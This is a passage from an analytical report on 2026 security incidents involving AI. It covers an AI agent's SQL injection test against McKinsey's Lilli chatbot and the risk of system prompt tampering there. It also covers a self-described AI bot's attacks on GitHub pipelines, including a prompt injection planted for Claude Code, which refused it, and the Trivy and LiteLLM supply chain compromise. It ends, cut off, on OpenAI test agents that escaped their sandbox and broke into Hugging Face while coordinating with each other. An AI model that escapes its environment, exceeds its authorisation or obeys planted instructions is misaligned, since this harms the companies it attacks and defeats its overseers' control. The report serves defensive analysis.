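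If Bloomberg's account is right, the group needed little money, and nothing in it suggests that AI helped them get in. But a contractor's login gives much the same advantage that puts insiders at OC3 on RAND's scale, so it would be misleading to call them outsiders with no resources. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

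The group gained access to a running copy of the model, and there is no report that it obtained the weights. Anthropic could therefore end the group's access by closing the route through the vendor, but the group would keep anything the model had already written for it. If that included a list of unpatched software flaws, the list would stay useful until the software's makers fixed them.

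## An AI agent against a company's internal chatbot: McKinsey's Lilli

Buying stolen model access only gets people answers to their own questions, but an intruder in a company's chatbot could read everyone else's questions and might be able to change the answers. In March 2026, CodeWall, a small security firm, reported that its AI agent had gained this kind of access to Lilli, the internal chatbot of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall was testing for flaws and reported them to McKinsey. It also sells such tests, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* points out that the hack also served as advertising.

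### What Lilli does and what it stored

McKinsey launched Lilli in 2023, and more than 40,000 employees can use it to search the firm's research, analyse documents and prepare work for clients. D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI security company Promptfoo, writes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that McKinsey has said that 72% of the firm was active on Lilli and that it handled more than 500,000 prompts a month.

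Lilli uses retrieval-augmented generation. McKinsey's technology chief at the time described the process to The Stack, a technology news site, in early 2025. When a consultant asks a question, Lilli searches the firm's documents by meaning and by keyword. A second model ranks the passages, a filter removes irrelevant ones, and a language model writes an answer with citations.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* lists what the agent could reach:

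| Content | Amount, according to CodeWall |
|---|---|
| Chat messages, stored as readable text | 46.5 million |
| Files | 728,000 |
| User accounts | 57,000 |
| AI assistants that staff had set up | 384,000 |
| Document passages for retrieval | 3.68 million |
| System prompts and model settings | 95 configurations for 12 types of model |

The messages covered strategy, client projects, finances, and mergers and acquisitions. Even a file name can be sensitive if it includes the names of a client and a company the client wants to buy.

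### How the agent got in

CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, was its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. CodeWall says its agent suggested McKinsey as a target. But Price told The Stack that he had first asked a model for high-profile organisations that had public rules for reporting flaws and met a few other criteria. So a person defined the search and decided to go ahead, and the agent then worked without human help.

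On 28 February 2026 the agent started with McKinsey's domain name and no credentials. It found public documentation for Lilli's API that described more than 200 endpoints, addresses where a program accepts particular kinds of request. Of these, 22 did not require a login, and one of them saved users' searches to the database.

This endpoint was open to SQL injection, a type of attack known since the 1990s. Programs use SQL to give instructions to databases, and often combine these instructions with text a user has typed. If a program joins the two into one piece of text, a user can type something that the database will carry out as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits a similar confusion in language models, but a program can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the user's values separately, so that the database treats them only as data.

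Lilli's developers had protected the values in this way but not the names of the fields that held them. In a hypothetical search with a field called "industry" and the value "steel", Lilli would have handled "steel" safely but copied "industry" straight into the database instruction, even though the sender of a request controls both. D'Angelo explains that the usual protection for values does not work for names, so developers have to protect names separately.

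The database's error messages repeated the field names, which alerted the agent to the flaw. The agent made 15 attempts, learning a little more from each error, until the database returned real data. It then used a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories. The application returned records without checking whether the requester was allowed to see them.

According to Price, the test took two hours and $20 worth of tokens. He said that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years, and that ZAP, a widely used free scanner, failed to find it when CodeWall ran it. Security analyst Edward Kiledjian argues in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* that the flaw was missed because most testing tools focus on the values in a request rather than the field names.

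### Changing the advice without changing the code

Lilli's database held its system prompts, according to CodeWall, including rules on which sources to cite and what to refuse. An intruder with write access to the database could have rewritten these prompts to change Lilli's answers to every employee, without releasing a new version of the program.

Suppose an intruder owns shares in several companies that McKinsey's clients might buy, and wants the clients to pay too much. The intruder adds a sentence to Lilli's system prompt telling it to play down risk when it values a business. A consultant then asks Lilli to value a company with a steady profit of $10 million a year. One simple method is:

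value = yearly profit ÷ discount rate

The discount rate is the yearly return a buyer would demand, and it should be higher for a riskier business. If 10% is appropriate, the company is worth $100 million. The altered prompt makes Lilli use 8%, which gives $125 million. The arithmetic is correct and the citations are genuine, so a busy consultant might put the figure in a report.

The plan could easily fail, because the model might not follow the added sentence every time and a colleague might question the low rate. The intruder also cannot choose which clients ask for a valuation. An intruder with little money or knowledge of finance would probably find it easier to read the messages about planned acquisitions than to influence the deals.

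CodeWall describes other possible changes, such as removing Lilli's restrictions on revealing internal data or making it slip confidential details into documents that staff send to clients. An intruder could also influence Lilli's answers without editing the system prompt because, as D'Angelo notes, altering the information attached to documents can change which passages the application retrieves, and so what the model writes.

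CodeWall says that a modified prompt leaves "no log trail". Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because whether the change leaves a trail depends on whether the company records changes to its database, keeps earlier versions of its settings and looks for unusual activity. With these measures, a defender could see, for example, that a prompt was changed at 3 a.m. through an endpoint meant for saving searches.

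A company can also keep an approved copy of each prompt and have a program compare it with the live one every few minutes. The copy should be outside the live prompt's database, since an intruder there could change both. Asking the chatbot the same test questions regularly would also help. If Lilli's valuation of an imaginary company stayed at $100 million every day for a month and then rose to $125 million, someone should investigate.

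Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends version histories, integrity checks and a way to reverse unauthorised changes. It also advises companies to consider after a break-in whether they need to recheck the AI's earlier answers. Restoring a prompt might take a minute, but it would not correct a valuation that a client had already used. To find the affected reports, McKinsey would need to know which version of the prompt had produced each answer.

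Least privilege could prevent the change. A function that saves searches does not need permission to edit system prompts, and a database can deny it that permission while still letting it save searches.

### What CodeWall showed and what McKinsey confirmed

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) said that the firm had confirmed a vulnerability and fixed it within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found "no evidence" that this researcher or any other unauthorised outsider had accessed client data or confidential client information. McKinsey did not confirm or dispute CodeWall's counts, or say whether an outsider could have changed the system prompts.

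Kiledjian thinks that CodeWall probably found a serious flaw but overstated what it had proved. He distinguishes between data an intruder could reach, data the intruder accessed and data the intruder took. Suppose a visitor finds an unlocked archive with 1,000 folders, opens three to check that they are real, and leaves without copying any. The visitor could reach 1,000 folders, accessed three and took none. Reporting that the visitor "got into 1,000 confidential folders" would make the incident sound much worse than it was.

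CodeWall's large numbers mostly describe the first category. A query can count the rows in a table without returning any of them. Copying all 46.5 million messages within the two hours would have meant retrieving about 6,500 a second, and CodeWall does not claim that the agent copied them. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws and determine their scope, but it also says the agent saw real employee identifiers and read search histories.

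McKinsey's statement is mostly about the second category, and only for client information. Both accounts could therefore be true. The agent may have been able to reach millions of messages about clients but looked at only a few employee records and some totals. But how reassuring it is to find "no evidence" of access depends on the records investigators had to examine. The flaw had reportedly existed for more than two years, and McKinsey did not say in its statement how far back its logs went.

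CodeWall reported 728,000 files and said that their names came with direct download addresses. A person close to McKinsey told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". If that is right, the agent found a list of files but could not have opened them. A download address may still require a login, and CodeWall did not publish a test that would show whether the files could be opened.

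The evidence about the prompts has a similar gap. The endpoint saved searches, so it must have been able to write something to the database. CodeWall says this access extended to the prompts, but it did not report changing one and published no evidence of what the endpoint had permission to change. Some later accounts, including Wharton's, refer to 95 writable system prompts, but CodeWall counts 95 "configs" in its post and does not say how many were prompts.

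The message count is also hard to reconcile with McKinsey's usage figures, though its size is plausible. At 500,000 prompts a month, with one answer to each, Lilli would have stored a million messages a month and needed almost four years to reach 46.5 million. It was about three years old at most. Usage may have grown well beyond 500,000 prompts a month, or the total may include messages that Lilli's components sent to each other.

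D'Angelo also says that the public record doesn't independently prove every count or step, partly because CodeWall did not publish the exact inputs its agent used. Withholding them was reasonable, since they might have helped someone attack another company, but CodeWall could have published redacted screenshots or logs. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's staff had read and corrected the post before publication. This makes major fabrication unlikely, though McKinsey has not publicly endorsed the figures.

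The AI Incident Database lists the case as an incident (*Incident 1412*) rather than a theoretical weakness because CodeWall reported access to a live system. The entry uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", and the only report it lists is CodeWall's own.

### How much the test says about amateurs

One person, two hours and $20 would fit easily within the lowest level of RAND's scale. But Price was a former cybersecurity consultant, and the $20 covered only the tokens, not the work of building the agent. It was also the cost of one success, while the estimate of about $50 per intrusion in the Cairn campaign included spending on sites where agents failed. CodeWall has not said how many other companies its agent tried without getting in.

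The agent was a specialised tool. *CodeWall launches with $4 million to offer autonomous AI hacking agents* (SC Media UK, October 2026) describes CodeWall's product as several agents with different tasks that record their findings in a shared map, so one agent can use a weakness another has found. Lin and colleagues' university test suggests that both the model and this kind of design matter. An amateur with an ordinary coding agent might have found the open documentation and the 22 endpoints but missed the unusual flaw in one of them.

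CodeWall's next two tests are more relevant to amateurs, because the flaws were simpler. In *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse*, the agent found an endpoint at Boston Consulting Group that accepted database instructions from anyone on the internet and returned the results. BCG had apparently built it for its own analysts. In *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform*, the agent took 18 minutes to find a username and password in a file that Bain & Company's website sent to every visitor's browser. CodeWall admits that any scanner could have flagged the password.

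An amateur could plausibly have made either discovery, although CodeWall's agent did more at Bain after logging in. It found another SQL injection flaw and a way to create new user accounts. An intruder who created an account could have kept access after Bain changed the leaked password. CodeWall says its agent learns from each test and had learned what to look for before it tested Bain. A first-time attacker would lack that experience, but someone could build it into a tool for beginners.

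Some companies leave chatbot data so exposed that an attacker can read it without an AI agent. Wharton describes how researcher Jeremiah Fowler found three databases without passwords that belonged to Sears Home Services, an American repair company. They held 3.7 million chat transcripts and 1.4 million audio recordings. AI may help an attacker find such databases sooner, but it does little to help open them.

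The McKinsey test is therefore good evidence that one experienced person with a purpose-built agent could cheaply find a serious flaw in a large company's AI application. It is weaker evidence of what beginners can do. The amateur OALABS studied, who used ordinary coding agents to enter at least 14 companies, is better evidence of that, although none of his reported victims was a system like Lilli.

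CodeWall told the Financial Times that its agent automatically stopped trying to access files and reported the problems once it had found them. A thief would still have had to copy the messages without setting off an alarm, search them for something valuable and find a way to profit from it, none of which the test measured.

### Permission to test, and the speed of the fix

McKinsey runs a vulnerability disclosure programme through HackerOne, a company that connects organisations with outsiders who look for and report security flaws. Digital Health Insights' *Autonomous agent hacks McKinsey's AI platform in two hours* (2026) says that the programme invites people to test designated McKinsey systems and lets them publish their findings after a fix. Under HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, each organisation sets the scope of its own programme.

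Price told The Stack that he considered McKinsey's policy explicit authorisation. He also said that CodeWall had asked for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action, when it reported the flaws. The agent had already accessed Lilli by then. Kiledjian objects that nobody has confirmed Lilli was one of the systems outsiders were allowed to test. Even if it was, he argues, permission to look for flaws does not automatically include permission to catalogue the contents of a live database.

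Whether a test like CodeWall's is allowed depends on the details of each company's rules. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* of McGraw Hill, an educational publisher, requires testers to stop and report immediately if they come across personal information. Under that rule, CodeWall's agent would have had to stop when it first saw an employee identifier. BCG's *Responsible Disclosure Program Terms of Use* forbid testers from accessing third parties' data and withdraw safe harbour if they do. The BCG database contained data licensed from other companies, so CodeWall may have broken those terms, depending on whether licensed data counts as a third party's.

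CodeWall emailed McKinsey on 1 March. CodeWall says McKinsey's security chief replied the next day. That same day, McKinsey closed all the open endpoints, blocked public access to the API documentation and took a development system offline. The Financial Times' source dates the alert to the end of February, but both accounts describe a fast response. BCG and Bain each fixed their flaws within two days of CodeWall's first message.

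CodeWall published its account of the McKinsey test on 9 March, a week after the fix. It waited longer with BCG (19 days after notifying the firm) and Bain (27 days). Kiledjian argues that McKinsey had too little time to finish a forensic review, look for similar flaws elsewhere and check whether anyone else had used this one. McKinsey was already telling reporters on the day of publication that its investigation had found no sign of access to client data.

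## From an automated bot to a poisoned AI gateway

CodeWall's agent got into Lilli through the application's own API, but attackers can also reach an AI application through the packages its developers install. In March 2026 the group TeamPCP did this with LiteLLM, a widely used open-source gateway to AI models. The group had first taken over Trivy, a security scanner. A month earlier, a GitHub account that described itself as an AI agent had attacked Trivy's build pipeline.

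### How a build pipeline runs a stranger's code

Open-source projects take contributions from strangers. On GitHub, a contributor copies a project's repository, which holds its code and change history, edits the copy, and opens a pull request asking the maintainers to adopt the edit. The project's build pipeline usually runs the new code to test it before a maintainer looks at it.

GitHub normally runs such tests without the project's valuable credentials. Some tasks, such as correcting a contribution's formatting, need more permission, so GitHub also offers a setting that runs the pipeline with the project's own permissions and secrets. This setting is dangerous when the project also tells the pipeline to fetch and run the contributor's version of the code.

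*hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), a report for the security company StepSecurity, describes how this happened to awesome-go, a popular directory of software written in Go. Its pipeline ran a quality check on every pull request but took the checking script from the contributor's copy. An attacker only had to edit the script and open a pull request. The script then ran without a maintainer's approval, using a token that could change awesome-go's code.

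A contributor can also hide a command in text that the pipeline handles, such as the name of a file or branch (a separate line of edits). If the pipeline pastes that name into one of its own commands, the computer may run the hidden command. CodeWall's agent exploited the same confusion of data and instructions in Lilli's database. Some projects made such attacks easier by letting any GitHub user start a powerful task with a short comment.

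*Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations* (Robinson, 2026), an advisory from the Open Source Security Foundation, recommends that projects never run outsiders' code with the project's credentials and that they give each task the fewest permissions it needs. It also recommends that they check who requested a task before it starts, treat names and comments as data, and replace permanent credentials with short-lived ones. Robinson notes that the attackers were exploiting weak settings rather than software bugs.

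### The bot's seven targets

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on 20 February 2026. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. It claimed to work from an index of nine classes of pipeline weakness with 47 variants. Over the next ten days, it opened at least 12 pull requests at seven projects. Six of the seven attacks tried to make the project's pipeline download and run a program from the attacker's server, and the seventh targeted an AI code reviewer.

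Reports differ on how many attacks succeeded. Sharma concludes that the bot compromised five of seven targets. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, counts six targets and considers it confirmed that the attacker's code ran in three of them.

| Project | Method | Sharma's finding | Cohen's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | altered script | code ran, token stolen | confirmed |
| Akri, a cloud computing project | altered script | code ran | confirmed |
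| Trivy | altered setup step | full takeover | confirmed |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | command in a branch name | code probably ran | unconfirmed |
| A scanner from the monitoring company Datadog | command in file names | code probably ran | unconfirmed |
| Ambient Code's platform | instructions planted for an AI reviewer | reviewer refused | reviewer refused |
| RustPython | command in a branch name | partly ran | not included |

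The two accounts largely agree about what happened. Sharma's count of five adds the two probable cases to Cohen's three, and Cohen's account stops on 28 February, two days before the attack on RustPython. Sharma's report also gives totals of four and six elsewhere. Counting the partly successful attack on RustPython would explain the six, and the four may be left over from an earlier version.

Of the two probable cases, Microsoft's has the stronger evidence. A step there that should have taken milliseconds took more than two and a half minutes, and afterwards the pipeline had stored the output of the attacker's command in place of the branch name. Datadog's log shows a similar delay, and its staff made emergency repairs within nine hours. But the log also contains a decoding error, and Sharma took the same error at RustPython as a sign that the attack had failed. That leaves three proven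 successes, a likely one at Microsoft, and one at Datadog that is open to doubt.

### Did the bot work alone?

Sharma treats hackerbot-claw as autonomous, while Cohen calls it "autonomous or semi-autonomous". Cohen's wording is safer because the evidence about the bot comes from its GitHub activity and its description of itself, and anyone can write a profile saying that a machine runs the account.

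At awesome-go, the bot made six attempts over 18 hours, and the first four failed. Either an AI agent or a person with a chatbot could have revised the approach each time. The variety of methods used in a few days suggests that a model helped, though all of them were already known.

Someone had also prepared the attack on Trivy. Boost Security's *MegaGame10418* (2026) traces a second account, which was created in mid-January and tried a similar attack later that month on what looks like a training repository. The account attacked Trivy's pipeline just after midnight UTC on 27 February, about five hours before the bot's campaign started by Boost Security's timeline. The attack lasted minutes and used a published technique for reading secrets from the pipeline's memory. Boost Security thinks the account probably obtained the token then. A Trivy maintainer wrote, based on the project's audit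 logs, that the same attacker was likely behind both accounts.

If so, the attacker may have held Trivy's token for more than a day before the self-described AI agent attacked the same pipeline. Boost Security says the bot's campaign used OpenClaw, an AI agent program, but its account of the earlier theft includes no evidence of AI use. The theft did not require unusual insight, since Boost Security's scanner had flagged the weakness in November 2025 and the free version could have found it too.

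### Instructions for other people's AI tools

At Ambient Code, the bot used prompt injection to attack an AI reviewer. The project used Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to comment on pull requests. Claude Code reads a file of project instructions when it starts and normally treats it as trusted, much as a chatbot treats its system prompt. The pipeline took this file from the contributor's copy of the project, so the bot was able to replace it with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change to the repository and post a false approval.

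The reviewer recognised the planted instructions, refused to follow them and warned the maintainers not to accept the pull request. The bot tried again with instructions that resembled ordinary review guidelines, and the reviewer refused those too. According to Sharma, the second review took 89 seconds and cost $0.39.

Sharma calls this the only defence in the campaign that worked, but the same report describes a second. The project had limited the reviewer to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments, so a deceived reviewer could have posted the false approval but could not have changed any files. Two refusals by one model are weak evidence of how often a better-disguised instruction would work. The project had also ignored Anthropic's advice by letting any GitHub user start the reviewer.

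If its profile was accurate, the bot ran on a model from the same company as the reviewer. A model that detects malicious instructions in a file may still carry out an attack for its own operator, particularly if the operator presents the work as security research.

The attacker also tried to use coding assistants on developers' machines. After taking over Trivy, the attacker published an altered version of its extension for VS Code, a code editor. Cohen reports that the extension launched five AI coding assistants with their permission checks relaxed and set them to collect credentials and information about the machine. An assistant could search for a developer's keys, so the attacker would not need to know where they were kept. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, removed the extension and revoked the token used to publish it.

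### A stolen token, replaced too slowly

Trivy searches software for known flaws and for passwords left in the code by mistake. Thousands of organisations run it in their build pipelines, where it often has access to their credentials. That access made it a more valuable target than most packages of similar popularity.

On 28 February, 19 minutes after the bot's code ran in Trivy's pipeline, someone used the stolen token to write directly to the repository. The attacker made the repository private, replaced it with an empty one and deleted every release from version 0.27.0 to 0.69.1. Cohen counts 97 deleted releases, while Xakep's *Взлом Trivy. Как атака на сканер уязвимостей привела к эффекту домино* (2026) gives 178. The attacker also left a joking note on the project's front page, claiming to have revoked the token and made everyone safe.

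Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026) reports that Aqua later told users it had not revoked all the credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, during which an attacker with one working token could have copied the new secrets as Aqua created them.

At first Aqua said only that this "could have" let the attacker stay, but Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that the replacement was incomplete and that the attacker kept access through credentials that still worked. The project's advisory, reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), calls the March attack a continuation of the February one. By the maintainers' account, the February theft made the March attack possible, although they have not shown exactly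 which secret the attacker kept or copied.

It is less certain that the same people carried out both attacks. Malware from the March attack contained the name TeamPCP. Aqua Security acknowledges that the name could be a false trail, but finds the attribution plausible because the tools and targets resemble those in the group's earlier work. In May, Xakep wrote that it was unknown whether TeamPCP had run hackerbot-claw or used access that someone else had gained.

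### Nineteenth of March: a trusted scanner turns thief

A pipeline usually requests a tool by a version label, which the tool's owner can move to different code. On 19 March the attackers moved 76 of the 77 labels on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines to their own code. Organisations using those labels ran the attackers' version the next time their pipelines started, even if they had changed nothing themselves.

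The attackers copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions onto the altered versions. The malware collected credentials and then ran the genuine scan, so users saw the results they expected. The attackers also released a new version of the scanner itself, 0.69.4, containing similar malware.

That release was available for a little over three hours, and altered versions of the add-on were available for about 12 hours. On 22 March the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public, so they had again kept or regained access. Aqua found no sign that the attackers had reached its commercial products, which it builds on separate systems.

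A pipeline can avoid moved labels by pinning a tool, which means requesting it by the unique fingerprint of its code. If the code changes, the fingerprint no longer matches. Pinning would not help if the pinned version was already malicious.

### Two malicious versions of LiteLLM

LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy in their pipeline to check for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name three weaknesses that they believe let the attackers in. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, the credentials for publishing releases were always available in it, and the pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version. The first two weaknesses gave Trivy access to the publishing credentials, although it only needed to read the code.

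Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* found that the scanning job had access to more than 230 secrets, including the login for the Python Package Index (PyPI), from which programmers download Python packages. On 24 March the attackers used stolen publishing credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's main code on GitHub, so a user who read it there would have found nothing wrong.

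PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026) state in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* that LiteLLM's pipeline automatically installed the malicious scanner. But in the logs that Boost Security sampled from 19 to 24 March, the pipeline had installed version 0.69.3, which was clean. The malicious version might have run in another job or on a developer's computer. Trivy remains the most likely source because LiteLLM and PyPI both point to it, but the exact route is unproven.

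LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) puts it at about three hours, starting from the first upload at 10:39 UTC. A user posted a public warning on GitHub at 11:48, 69 minutes after that upload, which fits Snyk's figure better. The difference matters because people and automated systems download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day, according to Snyk. At an even rate:

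40 minutes: 3,400,000 × 40 ÷ 1,440 = about 94,000 downloads

three hours: 3,400,000 × 180 ÷ 1,440 = 425,000 downloads

Neither figure is a count of victims, because some of those downloads would have been older, clean versions and a single company's pipeline may download the package hundreds of times a day.

The first malicious version ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. The second ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM, but a mistake in its code made it keep starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that nobody would have noticed the theft if the attackers had written better code.

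After the package crashed his machine, Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, investigated and reported the malware to PyPI. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how McMahon used Claude to confirm what it was and decide what to do. Claude also suggested the address for reporting it.

The attackers had also taken over the GitHub account of LiteLLM's chief executive. They used it to close the public warning, which was also flooded with 293 meaningless comments. Boost Security believes many of these came from accounts stolen from real developers. In just over three minutes, the attackers then made 70 of LiteLLM's private repositories public, including some set up for customers' live systems.

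### What a gateway holds

Like any gateway, LiteLLM holds its users' keys to their model providers, and it can connect to more than 100 model APIs. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* points out that an intruder in the gateway can expose a company's accounts with all its providers without having to break into OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Besides AI keys, the malware searched for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys for other servers and cryptocurrency wallets. If it was running on a Kubernetes cluster with enough permission, it tried to install a back door on every machine there. On an infected computer, the back door checked about every 50 minutes for a new program to run, so removing the LiteLLM package would not have ended the attackers' access.

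TeamPCP's spokesperson told Forbes, in *These Hackers Launched A ‘Nightmare’ Attack On AI Developers* (2026), that the group sells access to victims' networks, sometimes takes a share of a ransom and sometimes extorts a company directly. Stolen model keys can supply the resale market for AI access, but a cloud administrator's password may be worth more to a group that makes money in these other ways. The gateway was an attractive target because the machines that run it hold many valuable credentials of both kinds.

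Many LiteLLM users were unaffected. The hosted service was safe, and so was the official ready-made image of the gateway, because the image's builders had pinned the versions of its components. Techzine's *TeamPCP vergiftigt Python-libraries via supply chain-aanval* cites a count of about 33,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet at the time, but that count doesn't show how many were running the bad versions. The people most at risk had installed the package without choosing a version. Some didn't know they had LiteLLM, because another AI tool had installed it for them.

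### Later counts of victims

The totals grew over the following months as investigators found more stolen data. Xakep reported in May that Mandiant, Google's incident response company, had counted more than 1,000 compromised business software environments. It named Cisco, the European Commission and the AI training company Mercor among the victims.

A much larger figure, more than 2,500 organizations, appeared in August. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident monitor, gives that figure and also mentions 434,000 software pipelines. 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) traces both numbers to the security firms CloudSEK and Hudson Rock, and says Hudson Rock examined 195 terabytes of data.

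Later that month, news reports of two arrests gave further figures. *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged* (Otto, 2026) reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations. *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives more than 500,000 stolen credentials, and *Police Arrest Two Alleged TeamPCP Members Linked to Shai-Hulud Attacks* (Waqas, 2026) adds at least 300 gigabytes of data.

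| When reported | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | more than 1,000 | business software environments, by Mandiant's estimate |
| 11 August 2026 | more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines | stolen credentials, by CloudSEK's and Hudson Rock's count |
| 27 August 2026 | more than 1,000 organisations, 500,000 credentials and 300 gigabytes | TeamPCP's alleged attacks, as reported after the arrests |

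These figures count different things. Intruders don't necessarily use every credential they steal, so more organisations will appear in the stolen data than had intruders in their systems. The 434,000 pipelines come to about 170 per organisation, which suggests that the figure counts individual automated tasks or runs. It is unclear how many of the 2,500 organisations lost data through LiteLLM and how many through Trivy directly. The volumes of data differ by a factor of 650, though the smaller one is a minimum.

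Some of the stolen keys were still valid almost five months after the attack, according to the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted by 24tv.ua. PyPI had removed the malicious packages within hours, but this did not revoke the stolen credentials, which each victim had to find and replace.

### Arrests, and how weak the attackers were

On 26 August 2026 Australian police charged two men from Western Australia, aged 21 and 23, with a combined 14 offences. The police allege that the men belonged to a "sophisticated cybercrime syndicate". The charges are unproven. Krebs (2026) says in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* that he learned the younger man's identity in June and had been in contact with him since. Private researchers had traced one suspect through leaked passwords and a ten-year-old gaming profile.

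TeamPCP's spokesperson described the group to Forbes much more humbly, as a loose set of teenagers and young adults who could not find paid work. The spokesperson said the Trivy and LiteLLM attack "wasn't highly sophisticated at all" and that nobody had expected it to grow so large. Both descriptions may be self-serving, since police have reason to stress the importance of an arrest, and a hacker who calls the attack easy is also mocking the companies that fell for it.

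The group's technical work was also uneven. It got into Trivy through a well-known weakness, and a bug exposed its malware in LiteLLM. The same morning, the group used its Telegram channel to announce a large attack, then drew attention to itself by defacing repositories. But moving dozens of labels and forging their histories took care and a good knowledge of GitHub. Aqua calls this more sophisticated than publishing an obviously new version. The malware also encrypted what it stole so that only the attackers could read it.

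TeamPCP fits poorly into RAND's OC2 level, which describes one person working for several weeks. The group had several members and had been active since late 2025. Before the Trivy attack, it had attacked exposed servers and clusters, including Ray dashboards like those targeted in the ShadowRay campaign. The group's budget is unknown.

TeamPCP could still have begun with very little money. The attack on Trivy needed a GitHub account, a known technique and a project with a dangerous setting. The group then used credentials stolen from Trivy's users to get into other projects, and stole more credentials from those projects' users. By the time it reached LiteLLM, it had access that a newcomer with the same skills and money would have lacked. In March, Boost Security thought TeamPCP had more opportunities than it had time to use.

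### What TeamPCP used AI for

The main evidence of AI use comes from TeamPCP itself. Forbes reports that the group used an AI agent to obtain the key to Trivy's GitHub account. Its spokesperson declined to name the tool that found the weakness, but said the group had used Claude to build some of the components that spread the malware and had not used it to look for further vulnerabilities.

Forbes confirmed that its source belonged to TeamPCP by checking the group's known accounts and seeing a promised message appear on the group's website. These checks support the source's identity, but not the claims about AI. The claim about the agent would make sense if TeamPCP had run hackerbot-claw, though the attacker had probably taken the token before the bot's campaign began. An investigator would need the agent's logs to determine what it did and how much a person guided it.

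AI probably sped up parts of the work, especially adapting code to different targets, but there is no good evidence that TeamPCP needed it to carry out the attack. A free scanner could detect the weakness in Trivy's pipeline, and stealing publishing credentials is an old method. In Murray and colleagues' formula, AI again most likely increases the number of attempts, since an agent can examine many projects and write a separate attack for each.

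Defenders can automate the same search. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko say their company, JFrog, had built an AI research bot to prevent such attacks, and that it found this type of pipeline weakness in other open-source projects.

### A second attack on LiteLLM

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers separated the stages of their pipeline and began moving to short-lived publishing credentials. They also added digital signatures, which let users check that a release came from LiteLLM and that nobody had changed it since. But LiteLLM (2026) reports that on 21 October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, which could steal credentials and let attackers run code on users' machines.

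In March the attackers had bypassed the pipeline and uploaded their versions directly, so a signature could have helped users tell those versions from genuine releases. A signature could not help in October, because the malicious version came from LiteLLM's own pipeline. The company withdrew the release and first said that the attacker had defeated several independent controls. It later warned that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, and published a corrected account two days after the attack.

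LiteLLM did not name an attacker in its announcements. The attack came eight weeks after the arrests in Australia, and there is no public evidence that it involved TeamPCP or AI tools.

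## AI agents inside Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability and had not told them to attack a real company. The agents were well resourced because they had OpenAI's models and computing power. But they carried out the whole intrusion themselves, and Hugging Face recorded it in unusual detail, so the case shows how well an AI platform withstands an attack that no human is directing.

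The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a "flag", to prove it succeeded. OpenAI says in its August 2026 technical report that two models took part in the intrusion. One was an internal research model that it never meant to release, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Both ran without the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests. The agents escaped their isolated test environment through flaws in a service that supplied their software packages.

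OpenAI also let outside researchers examine the agents' records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

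### From an uploaded dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face's servers automatically process the datasets users upload, so they regularly open untrusted files. The agents found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset, which gave them accounts to upload from. They then uploaded a specially prepared dataset that made a server return its internal files, including production credentials. A second flaw in the same system let them run commands on the server.

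| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July, 02:28 | First action in Hugging Face's log, involving a third party's server |
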